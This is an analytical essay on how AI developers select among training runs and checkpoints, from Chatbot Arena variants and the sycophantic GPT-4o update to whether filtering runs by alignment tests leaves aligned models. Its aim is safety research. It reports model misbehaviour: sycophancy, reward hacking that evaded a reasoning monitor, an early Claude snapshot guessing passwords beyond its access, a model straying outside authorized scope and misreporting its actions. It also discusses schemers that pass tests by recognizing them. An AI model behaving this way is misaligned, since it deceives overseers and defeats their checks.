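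These counts show how many versions Meta tested, but not how it chose among them. The researchers could not see the private scores or tell from the code names whether two models differed in seed, recipe or length of training. The organizers also did not guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one the public could use, so a company could choose one version for the ranking and release another.

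Singh and colleagues say it is very common for language model developers to have several final candidates. The candidates usually differ in their post-training methods or hyperparameters, and each does better on some tasks than others. Developers then have to decide which strengths matter most, and a clear lead on a popular leaderboard can settle the choice.

The researchers tested how much a company could gain by submitting more than one model. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model and two different versions of a larger one, both of which had reached the final round of Cohere's own selection.

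| Models entered | Scores | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 and 1069 | 4 |
| Two candidates for Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 and 1097 | 9 |

The copies are identical, so their 17-point gap comes entirely from chance in the prompts, opponents and votes. The gap is well within the margins of error of about ±21 points on each score. Even so, a company that published only the higher score would have moved up four places without improving its model.

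The two larger models probably differed in quality as well. If the published margins are the usual 95% intervals, equally good models would show a 38-point gap about 3% of the time. Luck could still account for part of the gap, and the company would not know how much.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of entering more variants, but they give two inconsistent figures for the gain in the best score. A summary at the start of one section gives about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text and appendix give about 50 points from 20. The lower figure is better supported. An example in the appendix assumes that the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With that spread, the appendix's approximate formula gives about 51 points for 20 variants and 45 for 10. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require a spread more than twice as large.

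An experimental Gemini model from Google took first place on November 14, 2024. An OpenAI model overtook it on November 20, and another Gemini model regained the lead a day later. Because developing a model takes much longer than a week, Singh and colleagues suspect that Google was already testing several versions at once. But a week is long enough to save a later checkpoint of the same run, so the timing does not show that Google had several separate runs to choose from.

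### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

More detail is available about OpenAI's choice to release a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version had turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, agreed with them too readily and sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive plans.

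OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company builds such updates. Each one involves new post-training, and staff often test many small changes to the training process separately before combining them in a single model. OpenAI then runs automated tests of the model's ability and safety, and experts talk to it in what the company informally calls a "vibe check". If the model looks promising, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving it to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using another version.

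*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose among versions of GPT-4o for this update. Engineers made many versions with slightly different recipes, aiming to improve science, coding and less definable qualities such as intuition. They kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, then tested these with users. A version known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

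The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH seemed off because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so management weighed these impressions against good results from the automated tests and the A/B test. The company released HH and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, user complaints had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring a version from late March known as GG. The restoration took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was also too sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. The company was again choosing between whole models, so it could not keep GG's abilities without also keeping its sycophancy.

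The sycophancy seems to have come mainly from the recipe. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, rerunning HH's recipe with a new seed would probably have produced another sycophantic model, although nobody has published such a test.

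The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching the problem, because OpenAI had used user approval both to help train the model and to help choose it. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, they may also prefer a flattering model in a comparison. The expert testers noticed the problem because they judged the model by a different standard.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to consider blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good.

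### What Anthropic reports about earlier checkpoints

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a system card with each major release, describing the model's abilities and safety test results. The company calls the checkpoints it saves and tests during training "snapshots".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 says that the company tested several kinds of model, including snapshots with safety training, "helpful-only" snapshots without it, and the final release candidates. Some snapshots did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others did better on hacking or autonomous work.

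Anthropic compiled the scores of all these snapshots in an internal report for the people deciding which safeguards the models needed. This is cautious because a high score from any snapshot counts as a warning, even if the release candidate scores lower. The public results come from the final model unless the card states otherwise.

Anthropic followed a similar process for Claude Opus 5. It based its risk assessment on the release candidate and on trends across earlier snapshots, according to its *System Card* (2026). It also disclosed some of the earlier snapshots' faults. One snapshot, for example, guessed passwords after being accidentally logged out of a service.

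The Opus 5 card also shows that a model's attitudes can shift between checkpoints of one run. Anthropic interviewed snapshots at regular intervals and asked, among other things, whether it had been right to create Claude. The share of answers leaning toward "no" rose from 0% to 18% during post-training, then fell to 9% by release. Anthropic does not intend to train for either answer and is unsure what caused the changes. If the changes are more than sampling noise, a developer's choice of when to stop training can affect views it wasn't trying to shape.

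When Anthropic finds a fault in a checkpoint, it often responds by training the model further. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the Opus 4 system card's description of an early checkpoint that sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research. Other early checkpoints occasionally agreed to help plan terrorist attacks when given certain instructions. Anthropic says several rounds of training improvements largely resolved such problems, and it does not describe switching to a different run.

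*nostalgebraist's shortform* argues that this process has an unstated stopping rule. If a developer keeps training and testing until a model passes, the released checkpoint is bound to pass, whether or not the underlying problem is gone. A researcher who co-wrote Anthropic's alignment assessment replied that the team had relied mostly on adaptive searches for bad behavior rather than a fixed set of tests, and had not tried very hard to make Opus 4 pass. The researcher agreed that training until the best searches find nothing would raise a similar concern.

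Outside testers may also receive a different checkpoint from the one customers get. A LessWrong post, *notes on claude 4 system card*, criticizes the lack of outside audit results for the final version of Opus 4.

Companies also choose checkpoints for internal use. Anthropic gave staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review. It published the system card in April, when it released the model to a small group of partners. Staff can therefore work with an early checkpoint for weeks before anyone outside the company sees test results for the final one.

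### What developers leave out

Developers disclose much less about the candidates they reject. Neither OpenAI nor the Times gives the exact number of candidates for the April update or the rejected ones' scores. It is also unclear whether any of the other finalists were less sycophantic than HH. If one was, OpenAI could have avoided the problem by choosing it; otherwise, it would have needed a different training recipe.

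Anthropic's descriptions of its release process mention "multiple" snapshots but give no number or rule for choosing among them. The Mythos Preview card refers to "production release candidates", which could mean the model had several finalists or could just describe the process in general. Developers often keep training details private too. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture, training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. Without such details, outsiders usually can't tell whether candidates differed in seed or in recipe.

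Companies sometimes report on models they don't plan to release. According to the blogger thezvi's post *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers two internal models. Anthropic did not expect to deploy one of them widely, even inside the company.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena's organizers permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Readers could then see how many models a company had entered before it announced a winner, but not the candidates it had rejected in its own tests.

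## How far does picking the best-scoring run change behavior?

Picking the best-scoring run usually changes behavior that the test did not measure by less than one standard deviation across runs. The best of ten runs scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the average on the test itself, but part of that lead is luck. The rest changes other behavior only to the extent that the behavior is correlated with the score.

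### The lead of the best run

Suppose a developer trains n runs of one recipe, tests each of them and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the winner's expected lead over the average, in standard deviations, is

eₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a run scores below x. The factor n is there because any of the runs can win. A run wins with a score of x if it scores x and the other n − 1 runs all score lower. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, lists the values for up to 200 runs.

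| Runs | Expected lead of the best (standard deviations) | Chance that one more run would beat them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 17% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1% |

The lead grows slowly because each new run is less likely than the one before it to be the best so far. Doubling the lead of the best of ten runs would take between 500 and 600 runs.

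According to Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, the best and worst of 50 draws from a normal distribution should be 4.5 standard deviations apart on average. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites an experiment by Picard (2021) with 50 image classifiers, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The expected gap between the best and worst classifiers was therefore about 0.45 points, close to the actual gap of 0.5.

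The best-scoring run's lead can be as small as a point or less. For Madaan and colleagues' ten language models with 7 billion weights, it would be about 0.3 points on HellaSwag and 1.3 on Big Bench Hard.

### How much of the lead is luck

A run's score depends partly on its real ability and partly on whether the test happened to contain questions it could answer. The top scorer is likely to be both better and luckier than average. Its score tends to fall back toward the average on new questions because the luck doesn't repeat. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, or the *winner's curse* when it affects something chosen for its high score.

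Ability and luck contribute to a lead, on average, in proportion to their variances:

expected real lead = (real variance / total variance) × measured lead.

If 60% of the variance in scores comes from real differences between runs, the best-scoring run will on average keep 60% of its lead over the average run when tested again. The best of ten runs would typically lead by 1.54 standard deviations on the first test and 0.92 on the second. The second test needs new questions, because a model that always picks the most probable token would give the same answers to the old ones.

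Jordan's estimates of true and observed variation show how much the real share of observed variation can differ between recipes. The last two columns apply the formulas above to ten runs.

| Model | Standard deviation of test scores (points) | Standard deviation of true accuracy (points) | Real share of variance | Measured lead, best of ten (points) | Real lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
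| Small image classifier | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Standard BERT, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% | 1.23 | 0.08 |
| Large BERT, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% | 3.45 | 2.97 |

For the first two models, choosing among seeds barely helps. Jordan checked this for standard BERT by picking the top 15% of 1,000 seeds on one set of questions, and those seeds scored only 0.09 points above average on another set. Choosing helps more for large BERT because its fine-tuning is unstable, although the figure of 2.97 is probably too high, for a reason given below.

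Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the formula on prompts. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and picked the version that scored best on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the winners kept between 1% and 51% of their lead over the average version on held-out questions. Across test sizes, the normal model predicted the share kept with an average error of 6 percentage points. The same arithmetic applies to models trained with different seeds, but these percentages don't carry over because the candidates were different prompts for one model.

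Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SOTA or Luck?* that luck added 0.9 points to the top score among 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. In their model, luck's effect on the top score among closely matched competitors shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

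A better test also helps the developer pick a better run. Suppose real differences between runs account for 60% of the variance in scores and luck accounts for the other 40%. If the developer quadruples the number of questions, the luck variance falls from 40 parts to 10, and the real share rises to 60/70, or 86%. The winner's expected real lead then grows by about a fifth. Training 19 runs instead of ten would increase it as much, but asking more questions is usually far cheaper.

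### Traits that nobody measured

Choosing by one score can also shift other traits. If r is the correlation between the score and some other trait across runs, a run that is one standard deviation above average on the score is, on average, r standard deviations above average on the trait. The expected shift from picking the best of n runs is therefore

expected shift = r × σ × eₙ,

where σ is the trait's own standard deviation between runs. The table gives the results for ten runs, counting higher values of the trait as better.

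| Correlation with the score | Expected shift in the trait | Chance that the chosen run is worse than average on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 standard deviations better | 20% |
| 0 | None | 50% |
| −0.3 | 0.46 standard deviations worse | 68% |

If a trait has zero correlation with the score, the chosen model's trait is a random draw that may land above or below average, as if the developer had trained one model and released it. Even with a correlation of 0.5, one choice in five gives a model that is worse than average on the trait.

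Luck weakens these effects because the part of a score that comes from luck is unrelated to other traits. If the trait has a correlation of 0.5 with real ability, and real ability accounts for 60% of the variance in scores, the trait's correlation with the measured score is 0.5 × √0.6 = 0.39. The expected shift in the trait is then 0.60 standard deviations instead of 0.77.

Animal breeders use the same reasoning to predict how selecting for one trait will change another. *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection* gives Falconer's 1960 formula, which multiplies the strength of selection by the genetic correlation, the second trait's standard deviation and the square roots of both heritabilities. For trained models, the share of score variance that comes from real differences between runs replaces the heritability of the selected trait.

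*Lecture 6*, a set of university notes on breeding, points out that selecting on a related trait can work better than selecting on the desired one if the desired one is hard to measure. Suppose only 10% of the variance in scores on a direct test of honesty reflects real differences between runs. Choosing by that test would improve honesty by √0.1 × 1.54 = 0.49 standard deviations, less than the 0.60 from the indirect score above. But the developer would have to know that the correlation was 0.5.

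Across seeds, the measured correlations between a model's score and its other behavior are mostly small. For D'Amour and colleagues' BiT image models, the rank correlation between accuracy on ordinary photographs and on ObjectNet was 0.47. Treated as an ordinary correlation, this implies that picking the best of ten models on ordinary photographs would add about 0.4 points on ObjectNet. On their sentence-similarity task, more accurate BERT models relied slightly more on gender stereotypes (correlation 0.21, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.40). Picking the most accurate of ten would raise the stereotype measure, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, by about 0.03.

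Clearer negative correlations appear when something other than the seed varies. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of medical image classifiers for one to ten passes through the data. Accuracy on familiar images often rose as accuracy on unfamiliar ones fell. This pattern came mostly from the number of passes rather than the retraining seed, so it mainly shows a risk in choosing when to stop training.

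The relationship was stronger when Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule of a model trained on risky financial advice. The correlation between training loss and alignment score reached 0.862 on one set of questions. At that correlation, picking the run with the lowest loss out of ten would lower alignment by 1.3 standard deviations. Lower loss on harmful data unsurprisingly goes with worse behavior, but the same need not hold for ordinary data. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 may be another case of harmful selection, since the version users preferred was also sycophantic, but those candidates were trained with different recipes.

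A developer with ten runs can hardly estimate these correlations. With ten runs, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.63 to differ significantly from zero, and reliably detecting a true correlation of −0.3 takes about 85 runs. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Safety, or Just Capability?* when they compared released models from several companies. The correlation between two safety tests was −0.64 across the first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but it was 0.02 across 18.

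### A few bits against many

Choosing among runs also has a weak influence compared with training. The answer to a yes-or-no question supplies at most one bit of information, and picking one of n runs supplies at most log₂(n) bits, which is 3.3 for ten runs and 6.6 for a hundred. Supplying 20 bits would take about a million runs.

The actual effect is smaller still. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) analyzes a similar choice, in which a language model writes n answers and a scoring system keeps the best. It proves that this changes the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most

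ln(n) − (n − 1)/n.

For ten answers, this is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats, or 2.0 bits. The same math applies to independent runs of a recipe.

Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights during training, uses a new signal at every step. Even reinforcement learning, where the signal can be just pass or fail, supplies far more information than choosing a run. Wong and colleagues' small model made 102,400 attempts during training, and at up to one bit each, the results could supply about 30,000 times as much information as a choice among ten runs. Much of that information is repetitive, so the ratio is a rough upper estimate.

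But all those bits concern the training objective. In the earlier example of birds and cars, models that rely on shape and models that rely on background score equally well on that objective. A developer can tell them apart by testing them on a single photograph of a bird in a city. If half of all runs learn shape, a developer with ten runs has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one that did, and one bit of information is enough to tell it from a run that relies on background.

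Even weak selection among runs can have a large effect on a trait that training leaves to chance, provided that runs differ widely in that trait and the score reflects it. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT averaged 19% accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped, but a developer who selected for that accuracy could have picked a copy that scored 66%.

If a training recipe produces some outcome with probability p, the probability that a developer choosing among n runs releases a model with that outcome is at most n × p, because at least one of the runs has to produce it. This limit also holds for a developer who repeats the training until a run passes a test, if n is the average number of runs this takes.

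### Where the normal curve misleads

The formulas for expected leads fail when each run either learns something or doesn't. In the earlier example, 20% of runs score 90 on a task and the rest score 30, so the average is 42 and the standard deviation is 24.

| Runs | Best score by the normal formula | Actual expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 52 |
| 10 | 79 | 84 |
| 100 | 102 | 90 |

After one run has succeeded, further runs don't raise the best score. If 80% of runs succeed, the average is 78 and the best of ten almost always scores 90. The best run then leads the average by only 0.5 standard deviations, not 1.54, because failures cause most of the spread. Large BERT's unstable fine-tuning probably has a similar effect, so the 2.97-point estimate of its lead is likely too high.

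In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), models learned to judge whether two shapes were the same, using five seeds that changed only the order of the data. For the two models that generalized best, most seeds did well on all three unfamiliar test sets, but one or two did much worse on all of them. Choosing a seed here mainly means avoiding the one or two that did badly.

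Rare outliers cause a different error. Some of Hu and Tang's rewritten instructions were disastrous, which made the spread of true quality look large even though most versions were similar. The normal formula therefore overestimated how much of a typical winner's lead was real.

The shift in the average also gives little idea of how often an extreme trait will appear. Suppose a model causes serious harm only if some trait is at least three standard deviations worse than average. Under the normal curve, this happens in about 1 run in 740. Picking the best of ten runs by a score that has a correlation of −0.3 with the trait raises the rate to about 1 in 230, although the average shifts by less than half a standard deviation. The normal curve is least reliable this far from the average, so the true increase could be smaller or larger, but picking from ten runs can raise the rate at most tenfold.

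## Does discarding runs that fail an alignment test leave aligned ones?

Discarding runs that fail the test can leave aligned ones, but only if some runs are aligned and others are not. If a training recipe always produces misaligned models, retraining until one passes only gives them more chances to pass by luck. Discarding runs also helps less if misaligned models can recognize the test.

Instead of keeping the highest scorer, a developer can discard any model that fails a test and train another. Here a model is *aligned* if it acts as its developers intend, whether or not anyone is testing it, and *misaligned* otherwise. Real models are aligned to different degrees, but two categories keep the arithmetic simple.

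### Filtering compared with training on the test

In 2025, Matt MacDermott argued that an alignment test is much more useful as a filter than as part of training. In MacDermott's example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, only 10% of which work, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model with it and runs the test only at the end. If the model fails, the developer discards it and picks again.

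Out of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 would be aligned and 900 misaligned. Ninety of each would pass the test, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of models pass, the developer needs between five and six attempts on average to get one that does.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds before the test.

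The odds before the test are 1 to 9, and the ratio in brackets is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds after a pass are 1 to 1. The ratio measures how informative a pass is, and if it equals 1, a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

Now suppose the developer penalizes the model during training whenever it fails the test. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training changes weights in small steps, so the penalty will probably turn a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that one is aligned falls back to 10%. MacDermott is less sure of the 10% than of the 50%, which follows from the assumptions, because nobody can be certain how a penalty would change training.

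MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first one who can do it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so people have time to prepare, and a correct translation is then only weak evidence that someone speaks French.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw something similar in an experiment on coding tasks. When they penalized a model each time a monitor found signs of reward hacking in its written reasoning, the model learned to hack in ways the monitor no longer caught. But Kaufmann and colleagues' results suggest that pressure on a model's reasoning does little harm to monitoring if it doesn't conflict with the rewards for the model's final answers.

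### Weak tests and rare alignment

The 50% result depends on fairly generous assumptions. MacDermott also considers a case in which only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. Passing the test then raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance.

Several weak tests could together provide as much evidence as a strong one, provided that they make independent mistakes. If each test passes 80% of aligned models and 40% of misaligned ones, passing one test doubles the odds that a model is aligned. Passing seven would multiply the odds by 128 and raise the chance of alignment from 1% to 56%. Only about one model in 270 would pass all seven, so this would take a lot of training runs.

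A better test can reduce the number of runs a developer needs, but only so far, because at least one run has to produce an aligned model. If 1% of runs do and the developer can afford ten, the chance of finding an aligned model is less than 10%, even with a perfect test.

### When all runs share one fate

MacDermott's calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. This is more plausible for a developer who tries a new idea each time than for one who reruns the same recipe with a new seed.

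Suppose a recipe has a 10% chance of producing only aligned runs and otherwise produces only misaligned ones. The test is still right 90% of the time, and its mistakes on different runs are independent. If the first run passes, there is a 50% chance that it is aligned, as before. But if the first run fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is aligned is only 10%, because the failure divides the odds by 9 and the pass multiplies them by 9. If the third run is the first to pass, the chance is about 1%.

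Now suppose one recipe in five produces aligned models half the time and the rest never do, so 10% of all models are still aligned. This case falls between the one where runs are fully independent and the one where a recipe's runs are either all aligned or all misaligned. The table compares the three cases for a developer who keeps rerunning one recipe.

| First run to pass | Chance it is aligned, independent runs | Chance it is aligned, partly shared fate | Chance it is aligned, fully shared fate |
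|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 37% | 10% |
| Third | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| Any, with no limit on attempts | 50% | 18% | 10% |

If a recipe's runs are either all aligned or all misaligned, and the developer can retry without limit, every recipe eventually produces a run that passes. The developer therefore has the same 10% chance of getting an aligned model as without the test. Misaligned recipes take longer to pass, needing ten runs on average compared with 1.1 for aligned ones.

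Setting a limit on failed runs in advance preserves some of the benefit. If the developer gives up on the recipe after two failed runs, a model that passes has a 37% chance of being aligned. With a limit of ten, the chance is 15%.

The problem here comes from the test's random mistakes. If the test gave every run of a recipe the same result, a recipe that failed once would fail with every new seed. The developer would have to move on to another recipe, and a run that passed would still have a 50% chance of being aligned.

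Discarding runs helps only to the extent that alignment itself varies between them. Runs that use the same training recipe but different random seeds can differ in whether the model learns to reward hack, but there is weaker evidence that they differ in broader misalignment.

Trying a new recipe each time makes the runs less likely to succeed or fail together, but doesn't rule it out. One commenter on MacDermott's argument pointed out that alignment might be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. If there is a 20% chance that half of all ideas work and an 80% chance that none do, the percentages are the same as in the middle column of the table, even if the developer never uses the same idea twice. MacDermott agreed that filtering matters only when some ideas work and others don't, but doubted that every idea would work even if alignment were easy.

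### What the failures reveal

If a recipe's runs are either all aligned or all misaligned, the runs that fail the test can be more informative than the one that passes. Suppose a developer trains five models with a recipe that, before testing, has a 10% chance of being aligned. That chance rises to about 99% if four models pass and falls to about 0.015% if only one does. In both cases the developer has a model that passed, so anyone who hears only about that model can't tell which happened.

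Developers sometimes discard a nearly finished model. According to *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026), OpenAI canceled the model's release in September 2026 after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was better than its predecessor in some areas but fell short on staying within its authorized scope and on telling users what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the earlier model on tests of both behaviors.

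This judgment covered a mixture of strengths and weaknesses, so it does not simply divide models into aligned and misaligned. Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and making it persistent enough to finish a task when it runs into difficulty. A stricter standard for scope could therefore favor models that give up too easily.

It's hard to say whether a new seed would have fixed GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI's problems may not have been confined to one unlucky run. In August 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI had paused training of Astra for two weeks and put a larger run on hold while it added safeguards. Problems in several models at the same time may have a shared cause, such as the same data or rewards,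 but they could also be unrelated.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that a developer fine-tune a base model and audit it several times during the process, using many different methods. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary and tries again with a changed procedure, repeating this until the audits find no such signs. If the attempts keep failing in the same ways, the plan is to stop, change course and explain why alignment seems out of reach.

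The essay warns that each repetition puts some selection pressure on the tests. A developer with excellent versions of all the methods it lists could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without seriously weakening the tests, but one with only two or three methods and some bad luck could let a misaligned model through after a handful of repetitions.

In MacDermott's example, by contrast, a pass on the thousandth attempt is as strong evidence of alignment as a pass on the first. The difference probably comes from two features of Anthropic's plan. The attempts usually share a base model, and if the misalignment comes from that model, rewinding only the fine-tuning won't remove it. The developer also uses each audit to decide what to change, so information about the tests gradually influences the training.

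### Are filtering and training really different?

As MacDermott acknowledges, developers use the scores of earlier models to decide what to try next. They also usually aim for the highest score they can get, not just a pass. Unlike blind resampling, this makes it possible to overfit to the test, meaning that scores improve on the test but not on what it is supposed to measure. MacDermott still thinks ordinary model development is much closer to blind resampling than to training on the test, and notes that overfitting to held-out tests is a far smaller problem in practice than overfitting to training data.

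The amount of information involved supports this, since discarding 20 models gives the developer at most 20 bits about the test, far fewer than training on it could supply. But discarding compares less favorably with training if the developer investigates each failure, because reading a model's answers and training logs gives much more than one bit. Investigating can also reveal the real cause of the problem, and fixing that makes the next model more likely to be aligned.

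A published reply to MacDermott goes further and argues that training signals and test signals are not separate kinds of thing. Almost any training objective is already correlated with alignment to some degree, so there is no neutral training process that a test leaves untouched. The reply applies Bayes' rule to each way of training:

odds after a pass = informativeness of a pass under that training × odds of alignment under that training.

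Training on a test can lower the first factor and raise the second, and the net effect depends on which changes more. The invented figures below illustrate this, and the first two rows show MacDermott's two cases.

| Use of the test | Models aligned before filtering | Informativeness ratio | Models aligned after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a filter only | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| In training, with no benefit | 10% | 1 | 10% |
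| In training, with some benefit | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| In training, with a large benefit | 60% | 1 | 60% |

In the last row, the test no longer works as a filter, but the developer is still better off and needs only one run. This matters for expensive models, because a developer who can afford only one or two runs can't count on one passing. The reply suggests that training on a test could have this benefit if it steers a model toward good values early on and those values persist as the model becomes more capable. That is a hypothesis about training that the formula can't test.

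According to the reply, filtering can also do harm. If misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones, the ratio is below 1 and the developer would do better to keep the first model. For example, a test that penalizes a model for admitting mistakes might reject an honest one. If 40% of aligned models and 60% of misaligned ones passed, filtering would lower the chance that the chosen model is aligned from 10% to 7%.

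The reply recommends using spare runs to find out which recipes are bad, and argues that this is always better than resampling until a run passes. The shared-fate calculation also supports the recommendation, because a developer who reruns a recipe that keeps failing ignores the most useful evidence available.

MacDermott's and the reply's positions are easier to reconcile when a developer has several tests, because it can train on some and hold others back. The held-back tests remain useful as long as they don't share the blind spots of the tests used in training, but this is hard to check. Readers of a safety report therefore need to know how the tests relate to the training. OpenAI addresses this in the system card for GPT-6 Astra.

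### Which misaligned models pass?

The assumption so far has been that every misaligned model has the same chance of passing the test. The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen argues that this chance depends on why a model behaves well in training. Mallen considers which motivations lead to behavior that training and testing will favor. Mallen uses "motivation" as a way to predict what a model does, without making any claim about what goes on inside it.

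A model might behave well because it seeks reward. Developers can expose such a model with a held-out test that credibly offers a high reward for doing something harmful, which the model will tend to do. Seeking reward therefore gets the model a high score in training but leads developers to reject it afterward. Mallen calls this a double bind, and it is a good reason to keep some tests out of training.

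A model might instead behave well because it aims to be deployed, either as an end in itself or as a means to some other long-term goal. Mallen calls the second kind a *schemer*. Failing a test would hinder a schemer's goal, so it is less likely to fail than a reward-seeking model. It might still fail if it misjudges its situation or if developers can examine its internal workings. In Mallen's view, testing and retraining should ideally favor the motivations developers intend, but they could also favor competent schemers if the tests are not reliable enough.

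This changes how useful a filter is. Suppose 1,000 independent runs produce 100 aligned models, 850 that seek reward and 50 that seek deployment.

| Type of model | Share of all runs | Chance of passing | Share of runs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 10% | 90% | 41% |
| Seeks reward | 85% | 10% | 39% |
| Seeks deployment | 5% | 90% | 20% |

The filter makes both an aligned model and a deployment-seeking model about four times as likely. With these numbers, filtering increases the expected harm if a deployment-seeking model is more than three times as harmful as a reward-seeking one. Mallen considers schemers far more dangerous, because gaining power would help with almost any long-term goal.

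Nobody knows what share of runs produce each kind of model, and the effect of filtering depends heavily on those shares. If one run in 10,000 produces a deployment-seeking model, filtering hardly matters for this risk. Mallen also warns that the whole account may predict little if a model's motivations depend mainly on the order of events in its training, or if models revise their goals by reflecting on them.

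Anthropic is more optimistic about catching such models, at least while AI is roughly at the level of human experts. It argues in its essay that about half a dozen different methods, each done well, should catch any dangerous misalignment at that level, because a model would have to evade all of them at once. It expects this approach to become less reliable for systems that reason much better than people. It also reports that thorough testing before release might have caught essentially every known case of naturally occurring misalignment. That is somewhat reassuring, but the known cases would not include a problem that no test can find.

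A developer also has to find out how often misaligned models pass, since the 90% figure in the examples is an assumption. Anthropic proposes that one team deliberately build misaligned models and another try to detect them. If the tests miss some of these models, the developer learns that the tests need improvement. Catching all of them would be only indirect evidence of safety, because naturally misaligned models could differ from the ones the team thought to build.

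### Models that suspect a test

Filtering depends on a model's test behavior being a good guide to its behavior elsewhere. That assumption has become harder to defend because recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Mallen warns that if developers respond to bad results by training on material that closely resembles their tests, the model may learn to behave well only in tests or become better at noticing them. Mallen thinks this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

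An aligned model may suspect that it is being tested, but it would act the same way if it didn't. A pass becomes less informative when misaligned models recognize the test and pass because of it. In MacDermott's example, suppose half of the misaligned models recognize the test and always pass it, while the other half still pass 10% of the time. The pass rate for misaligned models rises from 10% to 55%, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 15%. About nine in ten of the misaligned models that pass would have recognized the test. If the ability to recognize tests varies between runs, a developer who keeps discarding failures will unintentionally select for it.

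Adding more tests of the same kind would not help much, because a model that recognizes one will probably recognize the others. Tests that closely resemble real work may do better. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of improvement if both models were about equally likely to suspect a test, but if Astra was more likely to suspect one, some of the improvement might not carry over to real use.

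## Is choosing among runs natural selection on standing variation?

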